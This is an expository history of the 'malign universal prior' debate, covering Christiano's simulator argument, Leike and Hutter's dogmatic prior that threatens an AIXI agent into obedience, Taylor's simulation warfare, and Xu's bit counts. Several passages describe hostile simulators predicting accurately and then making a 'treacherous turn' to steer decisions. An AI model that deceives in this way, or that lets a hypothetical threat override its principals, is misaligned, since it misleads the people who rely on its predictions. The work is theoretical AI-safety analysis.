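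The loss bound supports him for a predictor that uses the universal prior. If the direct hypothesis is deterministic and has 1/100,000 of the current weight, the predictor's further excess loss is at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 16.6 bits. The predictor can therefore give the true next bit a probability of one half or less at most 16 more times. An AI that counts observers has no such limit, because after each mistake it can suppose that the copies whose data still match its own vastly outnumber the original.

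According to another comment in the exchange, the AI may not be making a mistake. A superintelligence would need very little computing power to simulate an AI at an early stage. If the attack works only when our AI correctly predicts millions of simulations, we should expect the superintelligence to run them. The AI's belief would then be true, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove it. Christiano thought that calling such beliefs true or false presupposes too much philosophy. He also thought it futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering a scenario that people can think of, which is a good objection to Yudkowsky's main advice.

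### A threat that nobody makes

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, put a hostile environment into an agent's prior without involving simulators. They study AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI calculates that expectation using a version of the universal prior in which each program is an environment that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.

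Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A policy's value is its expected average reward, with later rewards counting for less, so it also lies between 0 and 1. For any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, Leike and Hutter build a reference machine that makes AIXI follow it.

They start with an ordinary universal prior over environments, $\xi$, and define one more environment, $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ gives them. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ starts to pay a reward of 0 and does so for ever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell". They then choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and mix the two:

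$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The mixture $\xi'$, called the dogmatic prior, is itself a universal prior because it still gives some weight to every environment that $\xi$ includes. By the theorem, if the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and the value of continuing to do so exceeds $\varepsilon$ according to $\xi$, the next action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one.

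While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so their weights in the mixture stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Disobeying earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Obeying is worth more than $\varepsilon$ by assumption. This table uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a bad policy worth 0.05, and assumes that disobeying would earn the maximum reward if there were no threat.

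| | Value in $\nu$ (99% of the weight) | Value in $\xi$ (1% of the weight) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Disobey | 0 | 1 | about 0.01 |

The agent accepts a twentieth of the reward it could have had. It would rebel only if it expected a reward of less than about 0.01 for obeying.

Experience never corrects this. Each hard-coded departure described earlier had a date, and a normal observation on that date eliminated the program. The threat in $\nu$ depends on what the agent does, so it can remain untested for ever. The predictions of $\nu$ and $\xi$ differ only if the agent disobeys, which it never does because it believes the threat. After a million steps of obedience, $\nu$ still has 99 per cent of the weight. AIXI does learn to predict the results of the actions it takes correctly, but it doesn't necessarily learn what other actions would have caused.

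This can make AIXI worse than a coin toss at predicting bits. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to an average reward of 1/3, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. The threat fails if the agent cares only about its next reward, because later punishment then doesn't affect its choice.

Leike and Hutter suggest making the agent explore more than its expected rewards would justify. Tor Lattimore had already designed such an agent, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever machine defines its prior. But it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Trying such an action corrects the agent's belief if the danger isn't real, but ruins the agent if it is.

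### Making every action equally good

Leike and Hutter's other construction, the indifference prior, removes all preferences from an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. If there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, the new machine requires every program to begin with $m$ extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action at that step before passing it to the environment.

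Suppose the agent lives for one step and an ordinary program rewards action 1. On the new machine, that program comes in two versions of equal length, one that rewards action 1 and one that rewards action 0. The same happens for every program and every step, so all sequences of actions have the same expected reward and every policy is optimal. AIXI's behavior then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

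### Whether a natural machine avoids the problem

For pure prediction, the invariance theorem ensures that changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on total error. Leike and Hutter show that nothing similar holds for AIXI. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments under a universal prior. As a result of the dependence on the machine, a policy of always doing nothing can score almost as high on this measure as any policy can, given a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, dependent on the machine.

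The weight of a hostile hypothesis under the universal prior also depends on the choice of machine. If the policy and the punishment take 40 bits to add to an ordinary environment, $\nu$ might have about a trillionth of that environment's weight on the ordinary machine. On the rigged machine it has 99 times the weight of everything else, although the agent's data are the same. Another machine could make $\nu$ far lighter than a trillionth. The theorem isn't evidence that ordinary machines favor hostile hypotheses, because Leike and Hutter built the rigged machines to produce bad results.

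The usual reply is that we should use a natural machine. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes them so. They discuss strengthening the interpreter test described earlier by requiring a short interpreter in both directions. The indifference prior fails this test for a long-lived agent, because running ordinary programs on its machine takes $m$ extra bits. The dogmatic prior does much better, because running ordinary programs on its machine takes only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, which is 7 in the example. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the ordinary machine, $\varepsilon$ and the policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" is very short. Kolmogorov was willing to accept differences of hundreds of bits between reasonable machines, but in this example 7 bits in one direction and a short description in the other are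 enough to paralyse an agent.

The stronger test still requires agreement on which universal machine to use. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without such an agreement. He considered how likely universal machines are to imitate one another, given the lengths of their interpreters, and looked for a stable set of probabilities over the machines, but found that none exists.

*The Wrong Razor* (2026) goes further and argues that description length is the wrong thing to measure. It shows that for any finite set of hypotheses, and any positive probabilities someone gives them, there is a self-delimiting code whose word lengths reproduce those probabilities to within a factor of two. The length of each word is $-\log_2$ of the hypothesis's probability, rounded up to a whole number of bits. The example below is for someone who has already decided that they are probably in a simulation.

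| Hypothesis | Chosen probability | Word length | Weight from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.70 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Direct hypothesis | 0.20 | 3 bits | 0.125 |
| Everything else | 0.10 | 4 bits | 0.0625 |

The weights add up to less than 1, so by Kraft's inequality the code exists. It makes simulation the simplest hypothesis, but another code would make the direct hypothesis simplest. So until someone justifies the code, calling a prior a simplicity prior puts almost no limit on the odds between a few hypotheses.

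*The Wrong Razor* also rejects the defence based on natural machines, because the ranking of policies would still depend on the machine. It proposes choosing the weakest correct description, roughly the one that rules out the least, instead of the shortest. The proof that this choice is optimal assumes that the demands on the agent will grow in a way that makes the ones it hasn't yet met interchangeable. Someone who doubts that there is a natural machine may also doubt this assumption.

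The appeal to natural machines is still a reasonable answer to the dogmatic prior. That prior depends on a machine with the policy and the punishment built in by hand, and nobody choosing a general-purpose programming language would do that. The answer is less useful against simulators. Even if nobody builds them into the machine, they can evolve inside a universe whose laws can be written as a short program on any ordinary machine.

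## Late 2016: Christiano's argument that simulators dominate the universal prior

In November 2016 Paul Christiano published a blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, about simulators who evolve inside a simple universe. He argued that when someone uses the universal prior for an important decision, programs containing such simulators probably hold more of its weight than anything else, perhaps by far.

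Christiano had raised a similar worry in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), where he considered attempts to define a particular human mathematically using description length. He warned that someone simulating the human could control the result by changing the human's surroundings. His 2016 post added reasons to think that the simulators would have short descriptions. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu expanded the argument and gave some of the lengths in bytes. People now call a prior malign if, in predictions that matter, much of its weight lies on hypotheses controlled by agents who want to influence whoever relies on it.

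### The set-up and the premises

Christiano imagines that in 2020 somebody has built a camera for an AI. They collect a string of bits from the camera, condition the universal prior on it, and base economically significant decisions on the predictions. He ignores the computing power this would take because he is asking what the prior itself contains.

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor describes a more tempting use in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, which came out of conversations with Christiano and others. In her example, a person will sit in a sealed room and think for a year, then produce the next bits to reach a sensor. Anyone who can predict those bits gets the results of that thinking immediately.

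Christiano's argument has seven premises:

1. A program that describes the real camera has to spend many bits on where the camera is and how to read it. (Argued, without a figure.)
2. A few tens of bits are enough to specify a universe in which agents evolve and take control of most of what happens. (Estimated.)
3. A reasonable fraction of such agents would try to influence the universal prior. (Argued, but the fraction is assumed.)
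4. They could work out the simplest output rules and put data where those rules would read it. (Argued, assuming that they come to understand their physics completely.)
5. They would predict accurately for a while, and most of them would later make a false prediction that served their aims. (Assumed.)
6. By imitating only the data on which people base important decisions, they would save more bits than their own universe costs. (Partly a theorem. The size of the saving is estimated, and the agents' ability to do the imitating is assumed.)
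7. No program without agents achieves the same saving in fewer bits. (Estimated.)

If all seven hold, simulators have most of the weight when an important decision comes up, and they can choose what the prior predicts.

### Locating one camera

The direct hypothesis has to output exactly what the camera records. Christiano points out that this is not an especially natural sequence in terms of fundamental physics. To produce it, a program needs to specify how the camera works, how it is embedded in the physical world and how it moves through space. Fixed coordinates are not enough, because the camera is on a planet that spins and orbits a star.

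The program must also pick out one location among a vast number. Distinguishing the Earth from other planets takes some bits, and sinlging out this sensor takes far more. Even if the sensor were perfectly simple physically, the program would still have to specify which physically simple thing it was. Christiano gave no total, but he thought it would be much smaller than the complexity of existing compression algorithms, though high enough to leave "room for improvement". Hutter's 111 bits for finding a person and Finney's 300 for finding a brain-sized region suggest roughly how many bits the location alone would take.

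This premise is hard to dispute. All it establishes, though, is that a shorter program *could* exist.

### A universe with agents in it

Christiano calls the simulators "consequentialists", meaning agents with preferences, not followers of the moral theory. He thinks they take very few bits to specify, because the program only has to describe a huge universe with simple laws and run it for a very long time. Life probably appears somewhere and, if the universe is hospitable, gradually spreads. Eventually, agents control most of the universe.

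The universal prior does not penalize running time, so the long wait barely lowers a program's weight. A program can run for $2^{1000}$ steps before it prints anything, and that number is short to write down. The program also needs an output rule, which determines which features of the universe it prints as data. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the Game of Life, the rule might read one particular cell at a fixed frequency.

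The number of bits depends on the reference machine. As an example, Christiano guessed that Turing machines with only two to four states can probably implement universes rich enough for life. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that moves along a tape one square at a time. It looks up its current state and the symbol on the square in a table, which tells it what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. If there are $s$ states and $k$ symbols, the table has $sk$ entries and there are $2sk$ possible instructions for each, so writing out the table takes

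$$sk\,\log_2(2sk) \text{ bits.}$$

With three symbols, that is about 22 bits for two states and 55 bits for four.

Those are the bits needed to specify one particular machine. The simulators' weight comes from all the universes that contain them, so their total penalty can be smaller. If one four-state machine in a thousand would produce suitable agents, those machines together have a thousandth of the weight of all four-state machines. That adds a penalty of about 10 bits to the bits needed to specify four states.

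Nobody knows the real fraction. Stephen Wolfram (2011), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, describes the same difficulty in his search for the laws of our universe among very simple rules. He says that even the first thousand candidates include some that might be our universe. Rules this simple can behave in rich and complicated ways, but rich behavior doesn't necessarily include life, and we can't tell exactly what the rules do. Christiano's guess is therefore equally hard to confirm or rule out.

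### Why the agents would want to influence the prior

Agents who discover that their universe has simple physics can infer that a short program computes it. Their behavior affects what that program prints, and so directly affects the universal prior. If someone in another universe makes decisions using the prior, anyone who controls the prior can control those decisions. No signal passes between the universes, because the person using the prior has to take account of what short programs print, including the one whose output the agents decide.

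Christiano uses our own civilization as a guide to find a lower bound on how likely a civilization is to do something, rather than trying to predict what it will do. If our civilization would plausibly have a motive to do something, he thinks there is a non-negligible chance that we will do it. Even a chance of one in a thousand adds only 10 bits to the simulators' description, and he thinks the real chance is quite a bit higher. For many agents, the effort might take very few resources. They would also have plenty of time to simulate other civilizations first and find out how much influence they could gain.

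A deterministic universe either contains agents who make the attempt or doesn't, so we should read the one-in-a-thousand figure as a fraction of universes. If agents make the attempt in one in a thousand suitable universes, the simulators keep a thousandth of the weight they would otherwise have.

A loss of 10 bits can easily decide the comparison with the direct hypothesis. This premise also depends on people basing important decisions on the universal prior, because otherwise the agents have nothing to gain.

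### Finding the output rule

The agents can't see the program that computes their universe, so they don't know which part of the universe the program prints. Christiano thinks they could make good guesses. He expects humans to fully describe the laws and initial conditions of our universe within a billion years, and a non-negligible fraction of civilizations in simple universes to do the same for theirs. Such a civilization would know many formal languages, including Turing machines and cellular automata. It could find the shortest description of its universe in each, then focus on the languages in which its universe is simple.

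Next, the agents imagine that someone wants to extract a string of bits from their universe, and they list the ways to do it in order of simplicity. For a cellular automaton that starts with a single non-zero cell, one simple rule is to read the cell at that location. Most universes would have no such obvious location, but Christiano thinks that, given a full description of their universe, the agents could estimate how the probability is spread over the possible rules.

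They then send their data through the simplest channels. They can use many at once. Suppose one output rule takes 10 bits and two others take 12 bits each. Agents who control all three get a weight of

$$2^{-10} + 2^{-12} + 2^{-12} = 1.5 \times 2^{-10},$$

half as much again as they would get from the 10-bit rule alone. Sometimes two channels will conflict, for example if one rule reads a cell at every step and another reads the same cell at every second step. Christiano suggests that the agents then choose between them at random, with chances proportional to the channels' probabilities.

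None of this requires help from whoever set up the simulation. Nor must the agents give up much of their universe, since they need to control only the few regions that are simplest to read. (Christiano adds that they might come to give those regions a "pseudo-spiritual significance".)

The simulators choose a location because a short rule reads it, whereas the people who built the camera put it where it was useful to them, regardless of how easily a program could find it. This is a good reason to expect the simulators' pointer to be shorter, as long as their guesses about output rules are any good, which Michael Cohen disputed in 2021.

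### Accurate predictions first, a false one later

To influence a decision, simulators who control a channel must also make its data match everything the decision-maker has observed so far, because a program that prints one wrong bit drops out of the sum. They first have to get what Christiano calls a "foot in the door", by controlling the parts of the prior that people use for important decisions.

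The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, quotes Christiano's account of how the agents would do this. They search the universes they care about for places where someone uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They pick one at random, giving more important ones a higher chance. Then they write out the bits they expect the person there to observe, which would probably involve simulating that person's world.

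Christiano suspects that some agents would "play it straight" and always predict accurately. He expects most to have some agenda and, at some point, to distort a prediction to serve it, which he calls the "treacherous turn". In Taylor's example, the agents would copy the sensor data correctly until the person in the sealed room was due to report, and then print a report of their own. People who acted on it immediately would find out only a year later that the real report was different.

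Simulators lose their weight when they distort a prediction. Suppose they have 1,000 times the weight of the direct hypothesis and all of their programs print the same false bit. The prior then gives that bit a probability of about 99.9 per cent. When the true bit arrives, it eliminates every program that printed the false one, and the direct hypothesis dominates later predictions. The simulators therefore have a strong reason to wait for a decision with consequences large enough to justify the loss.

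How much the simulators can achieve depends on how many act together. If only one in ten distorts a given prediction while the rest remain accurate, the false bit gets a probability of about 10 per cent. Simulators with different aims might also want different false predictions. Christiano's word "most" allows for these possibilities but doesn't specify which holds.

### The anthropic update

So far the simulators seem to gain very little. Their universe and output rule may have short descriptions, but they still have to print *this* camera's data, out of everything they might have printed. If picking out the camera takes as many bits as it does under the direct hypothesis, then their universe, output rule and unusual motives all take extra bits.

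Christiano attributes the simulators' advantage to the anthropic update. The simulators want to influence people who use the universal prior for important decisions, so they ignore data that doesn't inform those decisions. The direct hypothesis has no such restriction, so it must specify the camera among all the places where a program could read bits.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, our universe takes 100 bits to specify and contains $2^{60}$ places to read data, all equally easy to specify. Only $2^{20}$ of them (about a million) supply data for important decisions. The simulators' universe, output rule and motives take 30 bits in total.

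| | Direct hypothesis | Simulators who imitate any data | Simulators who imitate important data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulators themselves | 0 bits | 30 bits | 30 bits |
| Picking out our universe | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Picking out the data within it | 60 bits | 60 bits | 20 bits |
| Total | 160 bits | 190 bits | 150 bits |

The update raises the simulators' weight from about a billionth of the direct hypothesis's weight to 1,024 times it. For the simulators, the two rows for picking out our universe and the data within it together measure the share of their output that imitates our camera, converted into bits, rather than the length of text in a program. If one in a million of their outputs imitates our camera, the two rows total about 20 bits.

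The example assumes that the simulators divide their attention among universes in the same proportions as the prior divides its weight, so our laws and initial conditions add the same amount to both totals. If the simulators gave universes like ours less attention, their total would be higher.

Christiano states the idea more generally, using two probability distributions. The first, $p$, is the universal prior on a particular reference machine. The second, $q$, is defined by picking at random from all the places, in all universes, where a civilization uses $p$ to do something important, giving more important places a higher chance. $q(x)$ is the probability that the data at the chosen place begins with $x$.

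On average over those places, no predictor gets a better logarithmic score than $q$. For example, suppose three quarters of the important data streams begin with a 1. A predictor that gives 1 a probability of 0.75 loses 0.81 bits on average. One that says 0.5 loses 1 bit, and one that says 0.9 loses 0.94, because its occasional errors cost so much. For any predictor $r$ and strings of a given length, the average extra loss from using $r$ instead of $q$ is

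$$\sum_x q(x)\,\log_2\frac{q(x)}{r(x)} \;\ge\; 0.$$

The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the average of $\log_2\bigl(r(x)/q(x)\bigr)$ is at most $\log_2 \sum_x r(x)$. This is at most 0 because the probabilities $r(x)$ add up to no more than 1. Changing the sign gives the inequality.

Suppose that simulators who imitate $q$ exactly start with a share $2^{-c}$ of the prior's weight. After the data $x$, their share is $2^{-c}\,q(x)/p(x)$. Take the logarithm and average over the important places:

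$$\text{average of } \log_2(\text{share}) = -c + \sum_x q(x)\,\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\ge\; -c.$$

The same reasoning applies to each new bit given the bits before it, so the average never falls as the data gets longer. This is what Christiano means when he says that the simulators' log weight can only increase on average. It holds until the simulators stop imitating $q$ to distort a prediction.

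The theorem is correct, but it doesn't by itself put the simulators ahead. It compares $q$ with any *single* predictor used in all the important places. Each place also has its own direct hypothesis, which predicts the data there better than $q$ does because it doesn't have to infer which place it is in. But these direct hypotheses start with little weight. If those for all the important places together have only a fraction $2^{-a}$ of the total weight of all direct hypotheses, then by the same inequality the simulators' average advantage over them is at least $a - c$ bits. In the table, $a$ is 40 and $c$ is 30, which gives the 10-bit lead.

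The definition of $q$ also restricts it to people who use the prior $p$. Agents whose universe is simple in one formal language have the most influence over people whose reference machine uses that language. In the passage nostalgebraist quotes, Christiano has these agents weight each spot by its importance and by the probability that its prior gives to their own universe and channel. If one civilization in a thousand uses a suitable machine, ignoring the others saves another 10 bits. The program doesn't have to specify the machine, because the agents can infer it from their own physics.

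Christiano later compared this kind of reasoning to "I think, therefore I am". A reasoner who considers only hypotheses that explain its existence and make its choices matter can rule out most programs before looking at any data, whereas the universal prior gives weight to those programs too.

Christiano admits that weighting by importance makes the real calculation more complicated than his simplified version. It also makes the result an average. People whose decisions matter little to the simulators get little or no share of $q$, and the direct hypothesis may well dominate their predictions. The argument also assumes that agents inside a program can work out something close to $q$. Since no program computes $p$, nostalgebraist doubts that these agents could find or simulate anyone who really uses it. Errors in the agents' imitation reduce their advantage by the average extra loss the errors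 cause.

### One in a million, or one in a billion

Christiano estimated the simulators' initial weight directly. Ignoring the part of $p$ that does nothing interesting, he thought it plausible that their share exceeds one in a million or one in a billion, depending on the encoding, which he called "an absurdly high number". In the notation above, that puts $c$ at about 20 or 30 bits.

One in a billion is a high weight because most specific hypotheses have much less. Hutter's 111 bits for locating one person correspond to a weight of about $4 \times 10^{-34}$, even before counting the laws of physics. One in a billion is more than $10^{24}$ times as large. The simulators have to divide their share among all the data streams they imitate, but they can divide it among a great many before any one stream gets less than $10^{-34}$.

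The estimate comes from judgment about several quantities nobody has measured. It has to cover the simulators' universe, an output rule they succeed in controlling, and the fraction of agents who try. If agents try in one universe out of a thousand, that alone uses 10 of the 20 bits in the more generous figure. A total of 30 bits leaves more room, but it would still be too low if universes with life needed programs of a few hundred bits.

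### A program that makes the update without agents

The simulators also have to compete with anything else in the prior that predicts well. Christiano thinks little else could compete, because if specifying the simulators takes only a few tens of bits, a competitor has to be about as simple and also make the anthropic update.

The obvious competitor to the simulators is a program that makes the update without any agents. It would contain a definition of $p$, look for data that people feed into $p$ when making important decisions, and print that data with the right probabilities. It would have no aims and would never distort a prediction. If it outweighed the simulators, the predictions would still be accurate even if the direct hypothesis had far less weight.

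Christiano expects this program to be longer than the simulators' because it has to specify $p$ inside $p$. That requires an interpreter for the reference machine's language, written in that same language. He says that even a simple model of computation is hard to specify within itself, and that even "simple" interpreters of this kind are far more complicated than the simplest universes written in the same language. The program must also define what counts as an important decision. A universe with agents in it needs neither the interpreter nor the definition, because the agents work out both for themselves.

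A program doesn't have to state what its universe will produce anyway, and this could also help the competitor. A short program might lead to a suitable interpreter without spelling it out, just as a short program leads to agents. Comparing the two requires knowing how often simple rules produce agents who make the update and how often they produce a computation that makes it without agents. Christiano has an intuition about this but no proof.

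### The inequality in bits

The simulators' cost $c$ has three parts. Let $S$ be the bits for their universe, including its laws and initial conditions, and $R$ the bits for an output rule that they succeed in controlling. Let $W$ be the cost of their motives, so that $W$ is 10 if agents make the attempt in one suitable universe out of a thousand. As before, $L$, $I$ and $P$ are the direct hypothesis's bits for laws, initial conditions and the pointer. The simulators outweigh it on data $x$ when

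$$S + R + W - \log_2 q(x) < L + I + P.$$

The term $-\log_2 q(x)$ is the cost of picking out our data from everything that the simulators imitate. If they divide their attention among the important places in proportion to the direct hypotheses' weights, this term equals $L + I + P - a$, where $a$ is the number of bits that the anthropic update saves. The long descriptions then cancel, leaving $S + R + W < a$. If the program without agents needs $A$ bits to make the same update, the simulators have to beat that as well:

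$$S + R + W < \min(a, A).$$

With Christiano's less generous estimate, the left-hand side is 30 bits. The update must save more than that, so the important places must have less than a billionth of the total weight of all the places where a program could read data. This condition is easy to meet if civilizations that use the universal prior are rare. If they exist around only one star in a trillion, and all stars are equally easy to specify, just ignoring the other stars saves about 40 bits. The simulators would then outweigh the direct hypothesis by about 1,000 to 1. But if $A$ were 20 bits, the direct hypothesis would outweigh the simulators by the same ratio, and the prior would predict the camera's data correctly.

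## 2017 to 2020: first objections and attempts to count the bits

By Christiano's reasoning, simulators outweigh the direct hypothesis when the number of bits needed to specify their universe, output rule and motives, $S + R + W$, is less than the $a$ bits that the anthropic update saves them. This sum must also be less than $A$, the number of bits a program without agents needs to make the same update. The first replies were attempts to find a predictor that would remove the simulators' saving.

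### Taylor's changes to the predictor

In her 2017 post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor uses her example of the person in the sealed room to test several changes to the predictor. Each change solves one problem but runs into another.

The universal prior cannot itself make the anthropic update because its hypotheses describe a stream of data but not the machine that reads it. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, calls this omission unreasonable, since anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it. He thinks the omission lends Christiano's argument some credence, though he still has many reservations. Taylor suggested using naturalized induction so that the predictor could make the update itself.

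Aliens could then attack it by building many copies of the predictor, feeding them guessed sensor data, and following the data with a message that would let the aliens take over the humans' system. Taylor calls this simulation warfare. If there are 999 copies and one original, a predictor that weighs them equally assigns the aliens' message a probability of 99.9 per cent.

The aliens could get around a predictor that ignores copies with simulated surroundings by using real planets, which Taylor calls zoos, and sending in nanobots to influence what the person in the room writes. An original Earth still has more influence over the universe than a zoo does, so the predictor could weight each copy by its influence. But someone would then have to decide which parts of the universe matter before the predictor had learned anything. If they overrated some region of space, the aliens could give their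 zoos access to it. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the weights right, and so was Christiano when she asked him.

She also considered limiting computation, which would penalize a hypothesis for the large surroundings it assumes. She doubted this would work, because a hypothesis can contain a compact reasoner that estimates how likely Earth is to be in a zoo, without simulating the aliens.

A commenter on the post divided the task into two parts: giving the true hypothesis a probability comparable to that of the hostile ones, and then getting the AI to act well while it is unsure between them. For the first part, the commenter proposed letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code with almost no bits, so that "find the place where this code runs" becomes a short pointer. This is the most promising idea in the discussion, since Christiano expected $A$ to be large mainly because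 of the bits needed to describe the prior within itself. It doesn't deal with zoos, because they run the same code.

For the second part, the commenter argued that hostile hypotheses have to agree with the true one for a long time. An AI that learns its goals by watching a teacher could restrict itself to what the teacher is trying to achieve during that time. Taylor thought this was a decent approach, if we are content for the AI to learn only the teacher's intermediate goals.

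### Would simulators bother?

*Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate on the forum LessWrong, lists a June 2018 post by a blogger called X4vier. The post's best objection was that searching for decisions to influence would use computing power that the simulators could put towards other things they value. In return, they would get a small amount of influence, shared with rivals who want something else.

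Christiano answered that the simulators could do the calculations once and send the results through many channels. He was less sure about cases where an exact simulation of history predicts much better than a rough one. He conceded that if exact simulations required too much computation, the prior might be benign once someone conditions it on real data. That would not help an AI that reasons about the prior without computing it, because the AI would be no better than the simulators at telling an accurate history from an inaccurate one.

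He argued that X4vier's objection about the small reward undermines itself, and X4vier agreed. If few simulators interfere, each newcomer gains a lot of influence, so more will join. They stop joining only when the influence is no longer worth the effort, and by then most of the weight belongs to manipulators.

This works only if a single civilization has enough weight. Suppose control of a decision is worth 1,000 times the resources used in the attempt, and a civilization's influence equals its share of the total weight. If each civilization has a tenth of the direct hypothesis's weight, civilizations benefit from joining until there are 990 of them, which leaves the direct hypothesis with 1 per cent of the total. If each has only a two-thousandth of that weight, even the first would lose by trying, so none does. The budget objection therefore can't be answered without knowing the weights,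 which the argument was supposed to establish.

### How many bits it takes to say that a prediction matters

A month later Vlad Mikulik restated the argument as the claim that, for some strings, a program containing a reasoner who decides to print the string is shorter than the program we would naturally think of as its source. He found this plausible for some strings but doubted it for most. He also doubted that anyone would act on the true universal prior. If no one did, simulators would have little reason to interfere.

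One reader objected that simulators gain no advantage by focusing on important strings, because if predictions of a string are useful to many people, there should be a simple reason why, and that reason should yield a short program for the string with no agents in it. Christiano replied that a camera some robot uses to make decisions is more important than other places on Earth but no simpler. If one string in a quadrillion matters, simulators who choose only among those save $\log_2 10^{15}$, or about 50 bits. He expected that a program without agents would need more bits than the simulators to make the same saving, but allowed that it might not.

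Christiano is right about the camera, but nobody in the exchange gave a number for $A$, and he agreed that everything depended on the constants.

### The lexical update

In January 2020 a blogger called interstice distinguished two ways the anthropic update saves bits. The importance update ignores unimportant data, and the lexical update concentrates on people whose programming language makes the simulators' own universe simple, without the program having to name that language.

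Suppose naming the language takes 40 bits. A program without agents has to include those bits, so $A$ is at least 40, however few bits it uses to define importance.

At first interstice suspected that the simulators lose these bits again elsewhere. They might want influence over universes that are simple in some standard language, while we use a different one. The harder it is to translate between the two languages, the less reason the simulators would have to care about people like us, so $W$ would rise by about as much as the lexical update saves.

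Christiano didn't see what role a standard language would play. The people using the prior have one language, and it sets every weight in the comparison, including those of their own world and the simulators' universe. interstice accepted this. Even if a short program could find the important uses of any given prior, someone would still have to specify which prior it should look for.

This reply answers interstice's objection but doesn't show how large the saving is. If naming our language within itself takes only 5 bits, the lexical update is worth 5 bits.

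### Xu's analogy and his four programs

In October 2020, Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrated the argument with an invented programming language called python^10. It is like Python, except that programmers must write every letter and digit ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The obvious program for printing "Hello, world!" takes 67 characters. A program can instead use Python's `exec` command, which runs the text inside a pair of quotation marks as ordinary Python. Writing `exec` takes 40 characters, but the rest of the program can go inside quotation marks at its normal length, so the total is 66.

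Going through `exec` adds 44 characters, counting the extra brackets and quotation marks, and saves 9 for every letter or digit in the original program, so it shortens any program with at least five of them. If python^10 had a security feature that Python lacked, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass it. In the same way, the shortest program for our data might go through a universe full of agents, if doing so saves more bits than it takes to specify the universe.

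Xu then lists four programs that predict what a person will type next:

- Simulate the person and their immediate surroundings.
- Simulate the whole Earth and find the person.
- Simulate the universe from its beginning and find the person.
- Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and print what the person types in their simulation.

He expects that describing the whole universe takes fewer bits than describing the Earth or a part of it, because the universe's initial conditions are simpler, even though the person is then harder to find. Picking out the typing is still likely to be very complicated. The program that contains another universe could be even shorter if that universe is simpler than ours.

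### Sixteen bytes for a universe

Xu uses the Game of Life to estimate how many bits it takes to specify the simulators. Programmers have competed to write it in as few bytes as possible (a byte is 8 bits), and their programs take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the 6-byte figure, reasoning that simulators can concentrate on machines where their universe is simple. A friend who competes in such contests told him that the 6-byte program contains about 4 bytes of information.

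| Part | Xu's estimate | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 4 to 6 bytes | the shortest known program |
| Starting pattern | 8 bytes | a guess that an 8-by-8 square of cells is enough |
| Output rule | 2 bytes | a guess |
| Total | about 16 bytes, or 128 bits | |

He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range, which is 80 to 8,000 bits.

The 6-byte figure depends on a convenient language. A reasoner has one reference machine, and simulators can't change it. If that machine resembles the language that needs 96 bytes, the same universe takes another 720 bits to specify, and the argument works only if some other universe with life happens to be simple on that machine.

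The starting pattern is even less certain. Xu points out that a 10-cell pattern can grow for ever, and that in a variant of the game a 12-cell pattern copies itself, but neither fact shows that intelligent life would follow. His guess of 8 bytes would be too low if no pattern of that size led to suitable agents. It could also be too high, because the prior adds up the weights of all the patterns that work, out of $2^{64}$ ways to fill the square. If one in a thousand worked, specifying the pattern would in effect take 10 bits instead of 64.

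Xu's estimate is about 100 bits higher than Christiano's 20 or 30 bits, which included the simulators' motives. The extra 100 bits lower the simulators' weight by a factor of roughly $10^{30}$.

### A megabyte on both sides

Xu compares the 16 bytes with the size of the data. By the time someone uses the prior for an important decision, it can be inferred from the data that they are using it, that the decision matters and which machine they have chosen. He thinks this data comes to at least a megabyte, or about 8 million bits, so every program that still fits it is at least that long. If specifying the simulators' universe takes at most 1,000 bytes, nearly the whole megabyte is left for specifying simulators who would want to influence this particular decision. Xu acknowledges "some cart-horse issues" with the figure.

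In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, one reader objected that simulators compete with the true explanation of the data, not with the raw data. Xu replied that he meant the data's description length. He added that talking about such a competition made little more sense to him than talking about a competition between the two "Hello, world!" programs.

The reader was right. No program that prints the data can be shorter than the data's description length, so the direct hypothesis and the simulators' program are both at least a megabyte long. Only the difference between their lengths matters, so the simulators don't have an extra megabyte to work with. The two "Hello, world!" programs also compete, and the one that uses `exec` is shorter by one character.

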